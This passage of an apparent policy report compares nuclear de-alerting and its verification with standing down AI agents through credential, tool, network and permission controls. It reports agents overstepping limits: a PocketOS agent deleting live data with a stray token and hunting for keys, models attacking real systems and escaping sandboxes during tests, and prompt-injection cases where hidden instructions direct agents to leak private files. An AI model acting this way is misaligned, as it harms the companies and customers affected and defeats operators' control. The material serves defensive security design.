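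The promise was easy to make, and Britain, France and China gave similar ones. In 2000, all five original nuclear powers declared that none of their weapons were aimed at any state. Ten years later, they left the pledge out of their joint statement. Kristensen and McKinzie find the omission disturbing, but outsiders could not have told from the missiles whether anything had changed.

Bombers were different because neither side needed inspectors to check them. In September 1991 President George H.W. Bush ordered all American strategic bombers off alert, and the Soviet Union announced that it would do the same. Satellites would show crews arming and dispersing the bombers again. Kristensen and McKinzie are a little less sure about NATO's fighter-bombers in Europe, whose bombs lie in vaults under the aircraft shelters. Crews could in theory load those bombs out of sight, although related activity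 would probably reveal it.

Standing down the bombers therefore met the Pentagon's demand for verification without causing the instability it feared, because both countries still had other weapons to rely on. Warner's dilemma is much harder to escape when a country has to stand down the weapons its safety depends on.

### What inspectors can find in a silo

A photograph of a closed silo doesn't show whether the missile inside has warheads. The START I treaty of 1991 dealt with this by allowing ten warhead inspections a year. *Ballistic Missile Silo Door Monitoring Analysis* (Edenburn and Trost, 2000), a study for Sandia National Laboratories, describes how these worked. The host country's crew removed the front section of a missile and took it to a nearby building. They covered the warheads with a blanket to hide their design, and the inspectors counted the bumps. The count took about twelve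 hours and the whole trip about ten days.

Inspectors can visit only a sample of silos, so what they can find depends on how many missiles the host has secretly reloaded. Suppose a country has N missiles that should have no warheads, it has reloaded r of them, and inspectors open n silos chosen at random. There are C(N, n) ways to choose n silos from N, where C(N, n) = N!/(n!(N − n)!). Of these choices, C(N − r, n) miss every reloaded missile. The chance of finding at least one is therefore:

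1 − C(N − r, n) / C(N, n)

Inspectors who open 20 of a country's 500 missile silos have about an 88 per cent chance of catching it if it has reloaded 50 of them. The chance falls to 34 per cent if it has reloaded ten, and to 4 per cent if it has reloaded only one. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding that one missile, they would have to open 450 silos.

Inspection by sampling is good enough when only large-scale cheating would matter, as is often the case with missiles. One hidden missile is of little use against an adversary with hundreds of warheads safe at sea. A country that wanted to disarm such an adversary would have to reload dozens of missiles, and the inspectors would probably find out.

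The formula leaves out time. It gives the chance of finding missiles that are already reloaded, but a country might reload them all between inspections. Edenburn and Trost calculated this risk for Russia's 154 SS-18 missiles, which could carry ten warheads each and which Russia was due to scrap under a later treaty. They assumed that Russia could reload eight missiles a day and so finish in about nineteen days. With ten inspections a year at random times, there is about a four in ten chance that any would fall within those nineteen days, and an inspector who did arrive might open a silo that the crews had not reached yet. Edenburn and Trost put the chance of discovery before the last missile was ready at a little under 25 per cent. The first inspection after that would be certain to reveal the cheating, but by then Russia would have 1,540 more warheads ready to fire.

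They then asked what it would take to have a 90 per cent chance of discovery before Russia had reloaded 30 missiles.

| Method (Edenburn and Trost) | What it can reveal | Checks needed per year | Approximate annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors open silos and count warheads | Whether a missile has warheads now | 2,000 | $20 million |
| Inspectors read sensors fixed to silo doors | Whether a door has opened since the last visit | 2,000 | $4.5 million |
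| Satellites photograph silos | Reloading in progress | 9,000 | $46 million |
| Aircraft photograph silos | Reloading in progress | 9,000 | $3 million |
| Door sensors report by satellite link | Any opening, as it happens | Continuous | $3.6 million |

Satellite photographs are weak evidence because they must be taken while the crews are at work. If a satellite misses the twelve hours in which a silo is open, later pictures will show nothing wrong. Sensors that report continuously are much better value for money, but Edenburn and Trost did not examine in depth how often they would fail, raise false alarms or be defeated by tampering.

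*De-alerting of Nuclear Retaliatory Forces* proposes a similar system. Crews would bury each silo under twenty metres of earth, and sensors on the heap would send an "undisturbed" signal every minute or so. To stop the host from faking the signal, the sensors would use the authentication developed for the instruments that monitor the nuclear test ban. Bulldozers would need hours to clear the earth. The scheme might satisfy the first half of Warner's objection, though two countries could still race to dig out their missiles.

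Only two of these methods, satellite photography and warhead counting, had a precedent in START. The treaty right to count warheads ended when New START expired.

Inspectors also need to understand what they are looking at. Karas considered disabling a missile's power or guidance instead of removing its warheads, but noted that an inspector who found the part missing could not be sure the missile had no backup unless the host provided detailed designs. Even piles of rock on silo doors would need a visit, since the host could build something that only looked like rock from above.

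### Warhead stores and submarines

Inspectors who watched the removed warheads in storage would still have to check the missiles, because the host might have spare warheads somewhere else and put those on. If they were already checking the missiles, watching the store would add little or nothing. Blair wanted both countries to disclose how many warheads they had and where, which Karas thought would require enormous changes in how both countries worked. Inspectors would also have to follow each warhead from its missile to the store and then guard the store, which Karas called formidable but technically possible.

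Stores are also tempting targets, so strict monitoring is essential. *Reykjavik Revisited*, which assesses several ways to de-alert, warns that a country could secretly ready a few weapons and use them to destroy the other side's whole stock. In the sampling formula, r may be only two or three, and a sample of twenty silos will probably miss those silos. How much cheating inspectors can tolerate therefore depends on how well the other side has protected its weapons.

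Monitoring can endanger weapons that rely on being hidden. Sandia National Laboratories' *De-Alerting Strategic Ballistic Missiles* concludes that silo missiles are the easiest to verify, because an adversary already knows their positions and a monitoring signal reveals little more. Truck-mounted missiles are harder to verify because a signal could reveal the truck's location. Submarines may be impossible to monitor without making them easier to sink.

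Karas found a partial answer for submarines. The United States could promise to keep them so far from Russia that they would need a day or more to come within range. Russia could occasionally name one and ask for it to surface within a few hours. Observers would fly out to confirm its position but report home only after a delay, by which time the submarine could be anywhere within hundreds of kilometres of that position. Karas also considered having the submarine release a radio buoy, but could not see how Russia would know the buoy came from the right submarine. Neither country is known to have tried either method.

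### Checking an alarm instead of a missile

A president who sees a warning of attack mainly wants to know whether missiles are in the air. Russia and the United States have tried to help each other answer that question directly. In September 1998 they agreed in principle to exchange early-warning data continuously. They first ran a temporary joint operation around New Year 2000, when people feared that computers would misread the date, and Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000) describes it as a success. In June 2000 they signed an agreement to build a permanent centre near Moscow. The White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000) lists minimising the consequences of a false warning among the centre's aims.

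The permanent centre stalled. Aviation Week's *U.S.-Russian missile warning center on hold* reports that the two governments had not settled who would pay or who would be liable if something went wrong. A later study, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Global Security Implications of Joint Missile Surveillance*, reported that the centre was still not operating. In 2009 a congressional commission urged the U.S. government to revive it.

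Even a working centre would have had limits. Karas reports that Geoffrey Forden, then at the Congressional Budget Office, warned that the Russians might suspect tampering because the Americans would process their data before sharing it. Those suspicions would be strongest in a crisis. A channel also helps only if people use it. Under a 1971 agreement, Washington and Moscow must notify each other immediately if their warning systems detect unidentified objects that could create a risk of nuclear war. As far as is publicly known, Yeltsin did not use the hotline to notify Washington during the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995.

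The United States and China have the beginnings of something similar for AI. In September 2026 the American government announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could help if, say, an agent from one country broke into a network in the other and officials had to decide quickly whether it was an attack. Those officials would still have to take the other government's word. The history of the joint warning centre suggests that the two governments should settle questions of money and liability early, and practise using the channel before they need it.

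### When one key is enough

The sampling formula is much less reassuring for AI agents. No source in the nuclear literature applies it to them, but the calculation is the same. Suppose a company has issued 500 credentials to its agents and says that it has suspended them all for the night. If one still works, an auditor who tests 20 at random has a 4 per cent chance of finding it. One may be enough to cause serious harm. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the company's live data with a single token.

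The formula overstates what inspections can catch here, because it only holds if the inspectors know where all N items are. Satellites can count silos, but an auditor who checked every entry on the list of credentials issued to the PocketOS agent would still have missed the stray token.

Copies cause a similar problem. An agent, unlike a missile, can be copied in a few minutes. An employee may start a second copy on another machine without thinking to mention it, and an auditor who confirms that the first copy has lost its access learns nothing about the second. Karas's inspectors faced the same difficulty with spare warheads.

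In the nuclear case, the solution to spare warheads was to watch the missiles instead of the warhead store. The equivalent for an agent is to check access controls instead of searching for every credential. The software company could set its live service to refuse all changes from automated accounts between six in the evening and nine in the morning. Neither a forgotten token nor a forgotten copy of the agent could then change the service overnight. This fails if the agent finds a person's credential, because the service would mistake the agent for that person. It also fails if the agent can pass its changes to another program that the service still trusts. But the company can list its access controls, and there are far fewer of them than places where a credential might be.

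### What the operator, a regulator and a rival can check

The operator is in the best position to verify a stand-down because it owns the systems. It can test all 500 credentials automatically every evening instead of sampling them. An engineer can also use the agent's credentials at seven to attempt a harmless change and see whether the service refuses it. Like opening the silo, this test shows what the agent could do at that moment.

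Activity logs are more like satellite photographs. They may show that the agent changed nothing last night, but not that it was unable to. They can help catch an agent that found another way in, provided the agent cannot edit them. Inventories, logs and access tests are ordinary security practice, and an operator could start using them now, but they don't help with a system the operator has forgotten exists.

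A regulator has to rely on what the company discloses, and the new American state laws, summarised in The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), mainly require companies to disclose plans and accidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has gone further by requiring annual independent audits of the largest developers, but these begin only in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

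These laws may reveal that a stand-down has failed if the failure causes a serious incident at a company they cover, but they do not require anyone to show that an agent lacks access on a given night. A year without reports could mean that the agents were properly restricted, or that they kept all their powers and happened to do no harm. The laws apply to companies that develop the most advanced models, and most companies that use agents are much smaller. The whistleblower protections may be the most useful part for verification, because an employee is likely to know whether the agents really lose their access at six.

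Outside evaluators could come closer to confirming a stand-down if they were embedded in the company, as some AI developers have begun to allow. They could watch engineers suspend an agent's access and then test independently whether the suspension works. The best-known outside tests, such as those of the UK's AI Security Institute, can't confirm this because they measure what a model is capable of, not which credentials a company has given it.

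Edenburn and Trost assumed that inspectors would arrive with too little warning for the host to hide anything, which they admitted was a significant departure from the START rules. Restoring an agent's credentials may take seconds, whereas reloading a missile takes twelve hours, so an evaluator who makes an appointment will see only that the company can stand its agents down. To learn whether it does so every night, the evaluator needs permanent access to the systems or a sensor that reports without anyone's help.

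A rival company or government is the least able to check a stand-down. It cannot see an agent's permissions from outside, and restoring them would produce no visible sign comparable to a bomber on an open airfield. The main technical proposal is hardware attestation, in which a computer chip provides evidence of what software it is running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program. The verifier sends the chip a random number, and the chip uses its secret key to sign that number together with the fingerprint. The verifier then checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the expected one. Because the random number is new each time, the machine's owner cannot reuse an old response.

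Cloud companies already offer attestation to customers who want to check what is running on a rented machine, but using it to prove a stand-down to a rival is only a proposal. Attestation would solve the problem of Karas's radio buoy, since the verifier would know which chip had answered, but not the problem of the spare warheads, because it reveals nothing about undeclared chips. An approved program might also pick up a new credential after it started, unless its design prevented this. Both sides would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which may be difficult if the manufacturer is in one of the two countries.

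In a mutual stand-down of agents that do AI research, the case that worries rivals most, cheating would have to be large to matter, as it does with missiles. A company that secretly kept one such agent running would gain very little. To pull ahead, it would probably need thousands of copies on a large number of chips, which fill buildings and use a great deal of electricity. Inspectors who visited a random sample of data centres might well catch this, though nobody has tested it. Nobody knows how many research agents would be enough for a decisive lead, and if the methods become more efficient, that number will fall and sampling will work less well.

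### Whether outsiders need to know

Warner called verification essential because the Pentagon was judging de-alerting as a way to make two adversaries feel safer about each other. But a government that only wants to prevent its own mistakes doesn't need other countries to verify what it has done. For example, a promise not to launch on warning protects the country that makes it even if no one else can verify it.

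The European Leadership Network's *Networks Statement on Nuclear Fail Safe* (2026) applies this reasoning to safeguards in general. It calls on every nuclear-armed country to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised, inadvertent or mistaken use of nuclear weapons, perhaps through an internal review. It points out that such steps require no negotiation, treaty or verification.

One can even argue for keeping a nuclear stand-down secret. An adversary that cannot tell when the missiles are off alert cannot choose that moment to attack, and it will not be alarmed by a return to readiness that it cannot see. Secrecy would therefore avoid both halves of Warner's dilemma. But it would also give the adversary no reassurance and no new reason to make its own missiles slower to launch, so the danger of a mistake on its side would remain. The secret might also leak at a bad time.

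Most companies that stand down an agent at night are like a government that only wants to prevent its own mistakes. They have nothing to prove to competitors, and publishing their stand-down schedules would mainly help attackers. They still need to verify the stand-down for themselves, because a company that wrongly believes its agents are restricted may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

The argument for privacy is weaker when other people would suffer from the mistake. A company saves money by leaving its agents running overnight, so it may be tempted to promise a stand-down and not carry it out. The car-rental businesses that relied on PocketOS had no way to check what its agent could reach, and they suffered from the outage. Customers in that position could reasonably ask for an independent auditor to test the locks at unannounced times and report whether they held. The auditor would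 not have to reveal the timetable or anything else an attacker could use.

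## Separating the parts: warheads from missiles, credentials from agents

A missile cannot cause a nuclear explosion without its warhead, and an agent cannot change a database without a credential that the database accepts. The simplest way to stand either down is to remove a part it needs. How well this works depends on how long it takes to put the part back and what happens to the part in the meantime. With an agent, it also depends on whether the agent can find a substitute.

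### Taking a missile apart

In the late 1990s Karas went through the physical ways of slowing a launch. They add very different amounts of time.

| Measure | Delay it adds (Karas) | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Remove warheads from silo missiles | Hours to days for one missile, weeks to months for tens or hundreds | Stored warheads are exposed to attack and theft |
| Disable power, ignition or guidance inside the missile | Hours, or at most days | Leaves little time to settle a crisis |
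| Block or disable silo doors | Hours for each silo | Crews must undo it for every repair |
| Keep submarines at sea on a lower alert | Hours | The other side cannot see it |
| Keep submarines out of range | A day or more of sailing | Russia could not easily do the same |

Removing warheads takes the longest to reverse because the same crews and equipment have to rearm the whole force. Karas expected the delay to come from refitting the warheads, not from driving them back to the silos. Blair warned that the United States had so few trained crews, vehicles and installation tools that rearming its silo missiles in an emergency would take years.

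Blair wanted weapons to take longer to launch but still considered this a major drawback. Edenburn and Trost's study of silo inspections assumed that Russia could reload 154 of its largest missiles in about nineteen days. If both figures were roughly right, Russia would have finished long before the United States, which is the opposite of timing equivalence. The American air force could have bought more equipment, but that would also have shortened the delay that de-alerting was meant to create. It could also have relied on its bombers, which Karas expected it to ready within days.

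Warheads removed from missiles need storage that is safe from both attack and theft. Karas judged that a small nuclear attack, or a large conventional one, could probably destroy a store whose location the enemy knew, unless it was very deep underground. The United States would have had to build such deep shelters at great expense. Without them, a few Russian warheads would probably have been enough to stop it from rearming its silos. Moving the warheads around on trucks would make them harder to hit but easier to steal, a serious worry in Russia at the time. Crews could instead put them in empty silos, where they would be about as hard to destroy as before. Blair believed internationally monitored stores would protect warheads from thieves better than missiles did, while Karas feared that a store might be less well guarded than a silo.

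Vladimir Belous, a Russian analyst, objected to the cost. Each missile would need an electronic simulator in place of its warhead so that crews could keep checking the missile's condition. Each of Russia's 19 missile divisions would also need a store for 180 to 200 warheads, with alarms and controlled temperature and humidity, and each store would cost several million dollars. Karas was not fully persuaded, because Russia had already agreed to scrap most of the missiles concerned, and if refitting was the slowest step, there was little reason to build a store at every base.

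Disabling a missile in its silo is cheaper than removing the warhead and would still rule out launch on warning. Both sides could reverse it quickly, so neither could get far ahead if the other had some warning that it had started, but they would also have only hours or days to talk. Blair suggested that removing the guidance set altogether might add as much delay as removing the warhead. That looks like the better option because the warheads would stay dispersed in their silos, although the guidance sets would need safe storage of their own.

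Blocking the silo doors is the crudest method. Crews can disable the opening mechanism or pile up rocks that only a bulldozer can move. They would have to clear the rocks whenever the missile needed maintenance. This would have been hardest on Russia, because its liquid-fuelled missiles were already past their intended lifetimes. An enemy could also lengthen the delay by destroying the bulldozers with conventional weapons. For truck-mounted missiles, Karas wanted any such measure to delay the launch but not the drive out of the garage, so crews would have to be able to reverse it in the field.

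Submarines at sea can be made slower to fire without losing their protection. American submarines were already on a lower alert while they travelled to their patrol areas, and could have stayed on it after they arrived. Another proposal was to remove the missiles' guidance sets and carry them on separate attack submarines. Removing warheads in port would probably have been expensive and inconvenient for the US Navy, but it would not necessarily have reduced the number of American warheads at sea. For Russia the problem was survival because, as Belous pointed out, one or two nuclear warheads or guided missiles could destroy its submarines in port while they were unable to fire.

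The delay gained by keeping submarines out of range of their targets depends on how far their missiles can fly, which can change. Karas noted that a Trident missile carrying fewer warheads might fly further, probably with less accuracy. A treaty that cut the number of warheads on each missile could therefore shorten the delay, even if the submarines stayed where they were.

### Arsenals kept apart in Asia

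For many years, China, India and Pakistan routinely kept their warheads apart from their missiles. Their missiles had not been on alert, so the separation was not a way of coming off it. India also split custody between institutions. Civilian scientists held the nuclear cores and the armed forces held the missiles, so several organisations had to cooperate before anyone could launch.

By 2026 the practice of storing warheads apart from missiles had weakened in China and India, which had both deployed some warheads, according to Kristensen and Korda's count. China has gone furthest, with its new silos and its work on launch on warning. India has begun to seal some newer missiles in canisters, which can hold a missile with its warhead already fitted. Pakistan is still thought to store its warheads separately, but the short-range missiles it has built to stop an Indian armoured advance would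 need their warheads early in a war to be useful.

This is partly because governments want forces that can survive an attack. A submarine on patrol cannot return to port for its warheads, so a country that sends nuclear missiles to sea has to give up separation there. Kristensen and McKinzie argued in 2012 that a large power's alert forces could push a smaller adversary towards keeping its own weapons on alert, or towards mobile missiles, as had happened in China. The three Asian arsenals are good evidence that a country can keep its warheads in storage for decades, but weaker evidence that it will continue to do so once it fears that an enemy could destroy the stored warheads or the missiles before the warheads could be mounted.

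The distance between a weapon and its carrier is also a poor guide to how soon the weapon could be used. The American nuclear bombs in Europe lie in vaults in the floors of aircraft shelters, a few metres below the aircraft that would carry them. Yet by 2002 NATO measured the readiness time of its nuclear-capable aircraft in months. Most of that time was presumably for preparing crews and aircraft, since raising a bomb out of the floor does not take months. NATO could shorten such a delay by training more crews, without moving the bombs.

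### Withdrawing a credential or telling an agent not to use it

An agent's credentials can be held by a separate program, much as warheads can be stored apart from their missiles. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out that the agent that chooses an action need not hold the credentials to carry it out. The agent writes a request for an action, such as deleting a file. A second program checks whether the person who set the task was entitled to authorise that action and, if so, sends the request on with the credentials attached. Surapani and colleagues want this check made every time the agent uses a tool, instead of one broad permission granted at the start.

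An agent that never sees a key cannot copy it or give it to an attacker, but it may still cause the program that holds the key to misuse it. Suppose an agent reads an email containing a hidden instruction to forward private files, and then asks the program to send them. If the program checks only that the request came from the right agent, it will send the files. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Keeping credentials outside the agent therefore prevents misuse only if the program that holds them also refuses the wrong requests, which is easy during a stand-down because it can refuse every request.

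If an owner leaves the key in place and tells the agent not to use it, the key has not been separated from the agent, and the restriction depends on the model. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had attacked real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. In some cases an older model continued its attack after seeing evidence that it was on the open internet, while the latest model stopped once it recognised this. The network does not explain the difference, so an owner who relied on the model's restraint would have been safe or unsafe depending on which version was running.

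Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers both to tell the model not to use the internet and to restrict its access. Testers should say "You should not access the internet" rather than tell the model it has no access, because a model that is told this and then finds a connection may conclude that what it sees is not real. By default, they should also run security tests in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model itself, keep the keys for that connection outside the sandbox, and check this setup before every test.

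Unlike a missile without its warhead, an agent without its credential may look for another way to complete its task. Anthropic warns that agents often do this when they cannot complete a task, and at PocketOS the agent searched for a key when its credential did not match. A company that withdraws an agent's credentials should therefore also take away any task that needs them, or tell the agent to stop and report when it is refused access.

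### Tools, network routes and running processes

An owner can also remove an agent's tools, the functions it calls to act on other systems. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers store and share code in collections called repositories. One common type of access token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. To summarise the reported faults in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools.

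The owner could hide the other 38 tools, but the token would still grant the same access. If the assistant could read the token and run its own code, it could contact GitHub without using the official tools. Replacing the token with one that can only read that repository is safer, because GitHub itself would then reject any other request.

Unlike both measures, cutting network routes can work against credentials nobody knows about. A stray token is useless to an agent that cannot reach the service that accepts it. The agent at PocketOS could not have deleted the company's data if its environment had blocked connections to the cloud provider.

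Anthropic and OpenAI both tightened their networks in 2026. Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in April and did most of the work before the incidents it reported in July. It set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, presumably with some exceptions, since Nolan describes the change as cutting off most outbound traffic. The company also reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to customer data or to its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Its internal services must now verify each other's identity before communicating.

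OpenAI made similar changes to its research systems after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. According to SecurityWeek, it redrew its network boundaries so that taking over one workload would not be enough for an intruder to reach the internet or the company's internal networks. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges. It is also investing in automated tests in which models attack the boundaries to find weak points.

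Those tests are needed because a sealed environment may not stay sealed. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from one by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic reviewed its own recent tests and found no such escape, but it did find that its models had used faulty settings in several sandboxes. None of these cases led to harm outside the sandbox. A blocked route protects well against an agent that makes an ordinary mistake, but less well against one that is good at finding security flaws in networks.

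The bluntest measure is to stop the agent's process, the running program that carries out its work. This ends its activity at once but leaves its credentials valid, so another copy of the agent could keep using them. Requests it has already sent may also go through. Karas discussed a similar measure for missiles. Both countries usually fit test missiles with explosives that can break them apart in flight on a radioed order, and could in principle do the same with deployed missiles. Military leaders resisted, partly because an enemy might learn the codes. The device would also gain only a few minutes, and the other side might already have fired back by then. Stopping an agent is much easier to undo, since its owner can start it again, but it also happens only after the agent has begun to act.

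### Issuing permissions task by task

Computer systems commonly grant far more access than anyone uses. Parkinson and colleagues cite one security company's finding that accounts across several cloud services used only 1 per cent of their permissions. Some of the excess exists because working out what each task requires is tedious for people. Agents receive their tasks as text, so software might be able to work out the access each task requires.

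Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested this in September with 600 written tasks for a fictional company. Each task had a label listing which of fifteen permissions it needed at a minimum, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Noyan's system grants a permission only if it passes three checks:

- The employee's department has the permission as part of its role.
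- A small language model that has read the task predicts that the task needs it.
- Company rules do not forbid combining it with another permission the agent would hold.

Noyan measured exposure by giving each permission one to three points according to its risk. An agent with all fifteen permissions has 31 points. Noyan trained the language model on 500 of the tasks and tested the system on the other 100. Limiting agents to their department's role removed 27.9 per cent of the points. The full system removed 84.4 per cent, and the language model accounted for almost all of that reduction. Agents kept just under five points on average, of which only about half a point was for permissions their tasks did not need.

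But 23 of the 100 tasks also lost at least one permission they needed. Before the experiment, Noyan had set two conditions for real use: fewer than 10 per cent of tasks should lose a needed permission, and on average at least 90 per cent of the grants of each permission should be correct. No setting met both. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger model that Noyan tried in place of the small one, blocked fewer tasks but granted more unneeded permissions.

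The 84.4 per cent figure somewhat overstates the benefit. It counts a wrongly withheld permission as a gain, so a system that refused everything would score 100. It also uses as its baseline an agent with every permission, which many companies would not allow. The reduction was still large, at 78.3 per cent, when measured against an agent already limited to its department's role. However, the tasks were synthetic, and no agent tried to carry them out.

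An attacker who can alter a task's description may also get the language model to grant too much access. The company rules are meant as a backstop, so Noyan tested them without the model. They reduced exposure by 11.5 to 13.6 per cent in three of the six departments and had no effect in the others. Where they reduced exposure, they also blocked between 6 and 31 per cent of legitimate tasks. Most of these tasks needed only one of the two permissions in a forbidden pair, but the rules removed it because the department's role included both. Noyan suggests applying such rules when the agent tries to use the second permission, but did not test this.

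Noyan's approach is attractive for a company that wants to stand its agents down at night, because an agent without a task would hold no permissions. The drawback is that nearly a quarter of tasks might stall or have to wait for a person during the day.

### Permissions that expire

Elastic least privilege, a proposal published in October by Parkinson and colleagues, would let an agent's permissions grow and shrink during a task. The agent starts with a small baseline set of permissions and borrows more from a separate program, the issuer. Each loan has a time limit and uses up part of a budget that refills slowly.

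In their example, permission to read costs one unit a minute, to write three, and to change settings nine. The issuer multiplies these costs as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. The main one is to have read material from untrusted sources, had access to sensitive data, and had a way to send things out or make changes, all in the same session. If φ is the share of that combination the agent already has, the multiplier is:

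1 / (1 − φ)

With one of the three elements it is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The issuer refuses the third element at any price.

Suppose a coding agent has read public fault reports, which count as untrusted, and must now repair a public project. Read access to the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Write access would also let the agent send information out, so read and write access together use 3 × (1 + 3), or 12 units a minute. If the agent reads for six minutes, adds write access for another six and then gives up both permissions, it uses 93 units, including a small surcharge for the second request. Holding both permissions for twenty minutes from the start would have used 240.

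Parkinson and colleagues also simulate an attack in which a hidden instruction directs the agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent gains access to eight private repositories before its budget runs out. It never publishes anything, because the issuer keeps a record that the agent has held sensitive data, even after its access ends. The user receives a single request covering 22 more repositories, which looks much more suspicious than 22 separate requests would.

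These figures come from an illustrative simulation, and nobody has shown that agents would try to save their budgets. In another study that Parkinson and colleagues cite, 6 of 11 models chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30 per cent of cases. The issuer's limits would hold even if an agent made no effort to save its budget, but only if every route to a system went through the issuer; a stray token would let the agent bypass them. An attacker could also block an agent's legitimate work by using up its budget.

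Expiry may be the part of the proposal most useful for stand-downs, because a borrowed permission ends without anyone having to act. In the example, it lasts at most an hour for reading and twenty minutes for writing. A missile, by contrast, stays on alert until a crew takes it off, and many credentials work until someone cancels them. If the engineers at the software company forgot to withdraw the coding agent's access at six in the evening, the agent would be back to its baseline by seven, unless it asked for more.

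### Harmless permissions that add up

Removing a warhead works because neither the warhead nor the missile can cause a nuclear explosion alone, and everyone knows which two parts to keep apart. With agents, the dangerous combination may be one nobody has noticed. Parisel's theory of least autonomy is an attempt to find such combinations.

In one of Parisel's examples, an agent in a finance department needs access to a restricted release. It can write to a file of evidence for reviewers, and a second agent reads that file and decides whether to open the release to the first. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but together they let the first agent influence the decision about its own access. If an attacker planted false evidence through the first agent, the second might open the release without anyone having broken a rule.

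A check on each agent's reach would miss this. Parisel's scale measures how far apart in the company an agent's permissions extend. Both agents score about 0.22, even counting what each could do through the other, and the example allows an agent up to 0.5. Parisel therefore adds two more conditions. Someone must have explicitly approved every strong influence of one agent on another, and no agent may be able to influence whoever controls its access. The second condition also rules out the reverse, where an agent that controls access can influence the agent it lets in. The same condition can keep apart departments that the company wants separate.

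The example matters for stand-downs because somebody has to give the credentials back. Suppose the software company let a second agent reissue the coding agent's credentials whenever a request described an urgent fault. The coding agent could then end its own stand-down by writing a convincing request. It would be safer to return the credentials on a fixed timetable or have a person decide. The theory cannot be used to predict how long a restriction would last, because it leaves out time and delays in cancelling access. It also measures distance only by where permissions apply, so it treats reading a file and deleting it as zero distance apart.

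### Which separations take time to undo

An engineer can reverse most of the separations available for agents by changing one setting. Restoring a hidden tool, restarting a process, reactivating a suspended credential or adding an exception to a network block takes seconds or minutes. Removing access may even take longer than restoring it, because some systems keep accepting a saved copy of an old permission for a while. In this respect, a stood-down agent is more like a NATO aircraft with its bomb stored under the shelter floor than a missile with its warhead stored far away.

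Real delay comes from work that somebody has to redo. After the breach at Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited, safer way to run code, then went through the remaining workloads one at a time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many of them stayed paused until engineers moved them to better-protected environments. The paused workloads resemble Karas's queue of missiles waiting for crews, and no single setting could have safely shortened the wait.

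An owner can also create a delay on purpose, such as by making the credential service wait an hour before it reissues anything, or by keeping a key on a device in a locked safe. The waiting period is only as secure as the rule about who may change it. Requiring a person's approval may not add much delay. Parkinson and colleagues cite one AI company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of the agent's requests.

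Whether a quick reversal is a weakness depends on what the stand-down is for. The software company may need its coding agent back within minutes to install an urgent fix, so a single setting suits it well, provided the agent cannot change that setting. Rival AI companies that agreed to stand down their research agents would get almost no reassurance from a setting that either could reverse overnight. They would need something closer to removing warheads, such as disconnecting the computers that run the agents and taking out parts that would take weeks to reinstall.

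## Reversibility: how past stand-downs began, held and ended

Since 1991, governments have taken whole classes of nuclear weapons off alert. Most of those weapons have never gone back on alert, so there is a good record of how nuclear stand-downs begin but little evidence of how they end. The record for AI agents is much shorter, and nearly all of it dates from 2026.

### Bombers, fighter-bombers and submarines

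On 27 September 1991 President George H.W. Bush ordered every American strategic bomber off alert immediately. He also told the navy to unload the shorter-range nuclear weapons from its ships and submarines. The Soviet Union responded within days by taking its own bombers off combat alert, and on 5 October it announced that its navy's shorter-range weapons would go into central depots. Britain said the same year that Royal Navy ships would no longer routinely carry nuclear weapons.

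Bush deliberately skipped negotiations. NATO had wanted to tie the removal of its nuclear artillery shells from Europe to talks with Moscow, but Bush said that "starting these talks now would only perpetuate these systems". Kristensen and McKinzie point out that the period was turbulent, since the Soviet Union was breaking up and thousands of its nuclear weapons were in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine.

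Western governments went on reducing readiness for another decade, again without a treaty.

| Year | Weapons | Readiness before | Readiness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | American strategic bombers | Some ready to take off at short notice | Up to a few days to load weapons |
| 1995 | NATO's nuclear-capable fighter-bombers | Minutes | Weeks |
| 1997 | American B-1B bombers | Off alert, but still in the nuclear war plan | Six months to return to a nuclear role |
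| 1998 | British submarine on patrol | Minutes | Days |
| 2002 | NATO's nuclear-capable fighter-bombers | Weeks | Months |

Most of these stand-downs included a plan for reversing them. The US Air Force gave the B-1B only conventional missions from 1997 but kept a "Nuclear Rerole Plan" for returning it to nuclear missions. By 2012, NATO required its aircraft to be able to go on nuclear alert within 30, 180 or 365 days.

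Russian readiness fell too, partly because the country was short of money. In 1992 Russia said it had halved its submarine patrols, and by 2002 it was sending out none. Its truck-mounted missiles also spent less time in the field. These changes were a doubtful gain for safety because they left more weapons where an attack could easily destroy them.

### Why the early steps went through

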